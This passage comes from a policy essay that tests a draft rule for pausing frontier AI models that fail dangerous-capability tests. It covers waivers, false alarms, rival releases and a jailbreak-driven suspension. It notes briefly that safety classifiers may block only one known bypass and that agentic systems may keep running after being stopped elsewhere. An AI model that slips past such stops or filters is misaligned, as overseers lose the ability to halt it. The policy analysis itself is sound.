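Suppose the model really can write attacks on well-defended software, and the developer expected this. It has a classifier, a system for closing suspicious accounts, and a plan to restrict the most dangerous functions to known defenders. When the model fails, the developer asks for a test of these protections during the hold. On day eight, the model fails one of the two retests, which confirms the danger. On day twelve, the outside tester finishes checking the protections and finds that they meet the published standard, so the model can go on sale after a four-day pause.

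A developer that prepares early therefore loses little more than the hold itself, which preserves the main advantage of an if-then commitment.

The suspension of Fable 5 is the closest real case. Under the draft, the reported jailbreak would first have led to a test. If Fable had failed, Anthropic would have had to block the dangerous function or, if it could not, withdraw the model, so customers might have lost access anyway. But an outside tester would have examined Anthropic's objections first. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

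The case also shows why a rule should leave the form of a restriction open until it is clear what the developer can carry out. The order applied only to foreign nationals but cut off every customer, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A block on particular functions might have been narrower in practice.

Access returned in stages once Anthropic's new classifier was ready. Perez values this kind of staged, evidence-based return and finds that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect it. The draft would require more than a new classifier, because blocking one known bypass is little evidence that the next will be blocked.

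### A real danger, no protections and a rival's release

In the third case, a model fails, a retest on day eight confirms the failure, and the developer's protections fall far short of the standard. The review body stops general release and wide internal use but lets a small team keep working on safeguards. On day 20, a rival releases a model that seems just as dangerous, and the developer asks for a waiver.

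The two officials must refuse the request, because a rival's release is not a ground for granting it. The developer can still send the review body a credible report about the rival's model, which must then be tested within three days. If that model fails, it is put on hold too. A rival that skipped its own tests has also broken the rule, and should face a heavier penalty than it would have for reporting a failure.

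This works only if the rival is within the law's reach. If it is abroad, the review body can stop the domestic model but not the foreign one, and attackers may already have the capability they want. The review body can still change the form of the pause, for example by giving hospitals, banks and software companies access so they can repair the flaws that the foreign model would find, but it can't approve general release without the listed protections.

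The draft's worst result is that the developer will lose customers to a less careful company, perhaps for months, while the pause may by then prevent little harm. The alternative is to let the review body permit the release of a dangerous model because another one exists, and the next developer would then cite that release to justify its own. Where the foreign rival is comparable and beyond the reach of the law, a legislature could reasonably disagree with the draft and allow a waiver.

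### Where the draft departs from zero tolerance

Wein observes that people sometimes want a simple, absolute rule but also want flexibility in enforcing it, and that zero tolerance is then the wrong policy. The draft rule fits this description because its first steps are nearly absolute and its later ones are flexible.

| Wein's feature | The draft rule |
|---|---|
| Full enforcement | Met: every frontier model takes every listed test, including models used only inside the company |
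| No prosecutorial discretion | Met: every reported failure leads to a retest and a decision |
| Strict construction | Partly met: a score past the threshold always counts, but the review body interprets terms such as "frontier model" |
| Strict liability | Partly met: the only accepted excuse is that stopping would endanger people |
| Mandatory punishment | Partly met: a hold follows unless two officials waive it, and the form of a later pause is open |
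| Harsh penalty | Absent: the minimum is a hold that may last only a few days |

If supporters of zero tolerance must justify each feature, as Lewiński suggests, someone who drops a feature owes a justification too.

The draft falls short on strict construction because someone has to decide whether a heavily modified old model counts as a new one. The developer should not make that decision, and any new interpretation should apply only to later models, as with companies' own frameworks.

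Strict liability allows one excuse, based on the rule's purpose of protecting people. If a hospital can't treat patients without the model, stopping the model may cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent.

A fixed pause would be a poor substitute for judgment because the three cases need different responses. A six-month pause would be absurd in the first case, wasteful in the second and possibly too short in the third.

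Some evidence from schools suggests that harsher rules do not improve behaviour. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Zero tolerance discipline policies* summarises a 2016 study by Curran, which used national data and controlled for fixed differences between states and years. State zero-tolerance laws predicted a rise of 0.5 percentage points in districts' suspension rates. Principals did not consistently perceive less problem behaviour, though their perceptions are an imperfect measure. The study is a reason to doubt that a longer minimum pause would make developers more careful, but it is not evidence against long pauses for models with confirmed dangers.

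### Answering Wein's queries

Wein's query list suits any rule that limits future choices. The first question is what prompts the policy. For the draft, it is that AI systems often cause harm without anyone stopping them. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening.

This supports the draft only indirectly, because Perez studied many kinds of real incidents, not failed tests. Perez also asked what was missing where a stop was possible but absent. For agentic systems, which act on their own, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop, which a rule alone can't supply. Such a system may keep running in one place after someone stops it in another, so developers should have to show in a drill that they can carry out a hold.

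The fourth query is why the people making the rule want to bind themselves in advance. They expect their judgment to be worst in the days between a bad result and a planned launch, so the draft binds them for up to 14 days. After that, the review body can use the results of a retest and has no launch of its own to protect. This answer depends on the review body being independent in practice, which no draft can guarantee.

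According to Allen, Wein also wants the list to make people think about viable alternatives. The obvious ones are a long automatic pause after a single failure and full discretion for the developer. The first would stop many safe models, and the second would leave the decision with the party that gains from release. Giving the review body discretion from the start is a stronger alternative. It would avoid some needless holds, but the model could advance while officials were still deciding whether to act.

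No developer or government has tried this combination of steps, so there is no direct evidence that it works better than any of these alternatives. The case for a hold also depends on what share of models that fail a given test are dangerous, which no one knows. Wein sometimes accepts "we have looked at other options" as a defence, and for now a supporter of the draft can say only that. A regulator could strengthen that defence by publishing, for two years, the result of every first test and retest and the length of every hold.

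### Waivers that become routine

Those who want a stricter rule can object that officials will grant so many waivers under clause 7 that the other clauses will have little effect. Refusing a waiver may cause visible trouble at once, whereas the harm from granting one may come years later or never. By one count, school officials waived zero-tolerance policies 30 to 40% of the time, and a pause rule waived that often would mostly bind companies without influence.

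Figures from safety regulators are scarce. NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 73 serious enforcement actions by the US nuclear regulator. In 54 of them, the regulator issued a notice of violation without proposing a fine. The 14 fines it proposed totaled $188,000, an average of about $13,400. These figures cover penalties, not waivers, but they show that a regulator with the power to impose severe penalties can use milder ones in most cases.

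*Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a set of slides critical of the regulator, says the regulator often accepts violations without formal analysis, although notices of enforcement discretion require one. It also says that Duke, an electricity company, asked for two more years to meet a fire-protection standard, and that the regulator refused after analysing the risk. The slides are partisan and one refusal proves little, but it is plausible that officials find it easier to refuse when they must first write down the risk.

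The second signature helps only if the second official judges the request independently. If each official would wrongly approve 20% of weak requests, two independent officials would both approve only 4% of them, but the rate would stay at 20% if the second always followed the first. One signature could come from the review body and the other from the department responsible for whatever the stop would disrupt. For example, if a city's ambulance dispatchers relied on a model, a health official could judge how many days they needed to return to their old system, and the waiver would expire after that many days.

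Expiry also means that if officials do nothing, the stop resumes, because both must sign again to prevent it. The legislature could add its own warning sign, such as a public review whenever officials waive more than one hold in ten. An outside audit would be useful too. When the nuclear regulator found in 1994 that its staff were granting notices inconsistently, its inspector general assessed the programme separately, as NRC's *Issue 180 Notice of Enforcement Discretion* records.

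Removing the waiver altogether might make the rule less secure. If legislators had no lawful way to keep an ambulance service running during a pause, they might well repeal the whole rule after a single night's disruption. Wein quotes Montaigne's similar claim that Roman marriages lasted because either partner was free to leave, though this is hardly evidence about AI policy.

### Holds that cost too much

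People who prefer discretion will worry more about clause 3. A government could try to use holds against a company it dislikes, and a rival could send in reports to cause trouble. Under the draft, only a score on a published test can start a hold, not an official's suspicion or a rival's report. The review body could still write tests that one company was likely to fail, so the same list of tests should apply to every developer, and changes to the list should not affect tests already under way. Developers should also be able to appeal to a court.

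Informal holds already happen without these limits. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest according to Perez. The arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. A company in that position has no published threshold to dispute and no set date when the delay must end.

Lost time is a more serious problem and could make the draft fail. In the earlier example of 20 tests, a safe model had a 64% chance of at least one false alarm per round. Over four rounds a year, that is about 2.6 holds, or up to 36 days. Few companies would accept this for a safe model, and in a close race the delay might be enough for one of them to lose its lead. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per test instead of 5%, the same calculation gives about 0.7 holds a year, or up to ten days.

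The loss matters less if every leading developer is under the same rule. On June 4, Anthropic urged the top laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to R&D World. But a foreign rival might not join. A regulator that raised the thresholds to avoid false alarms would also miss more of the dangerous models. The regulator would do better to start with a few well-tested evaluations for the worst dangers, keep outside testers ready so that most holds end within days, and add a test only after measuring how often safe models fail it.
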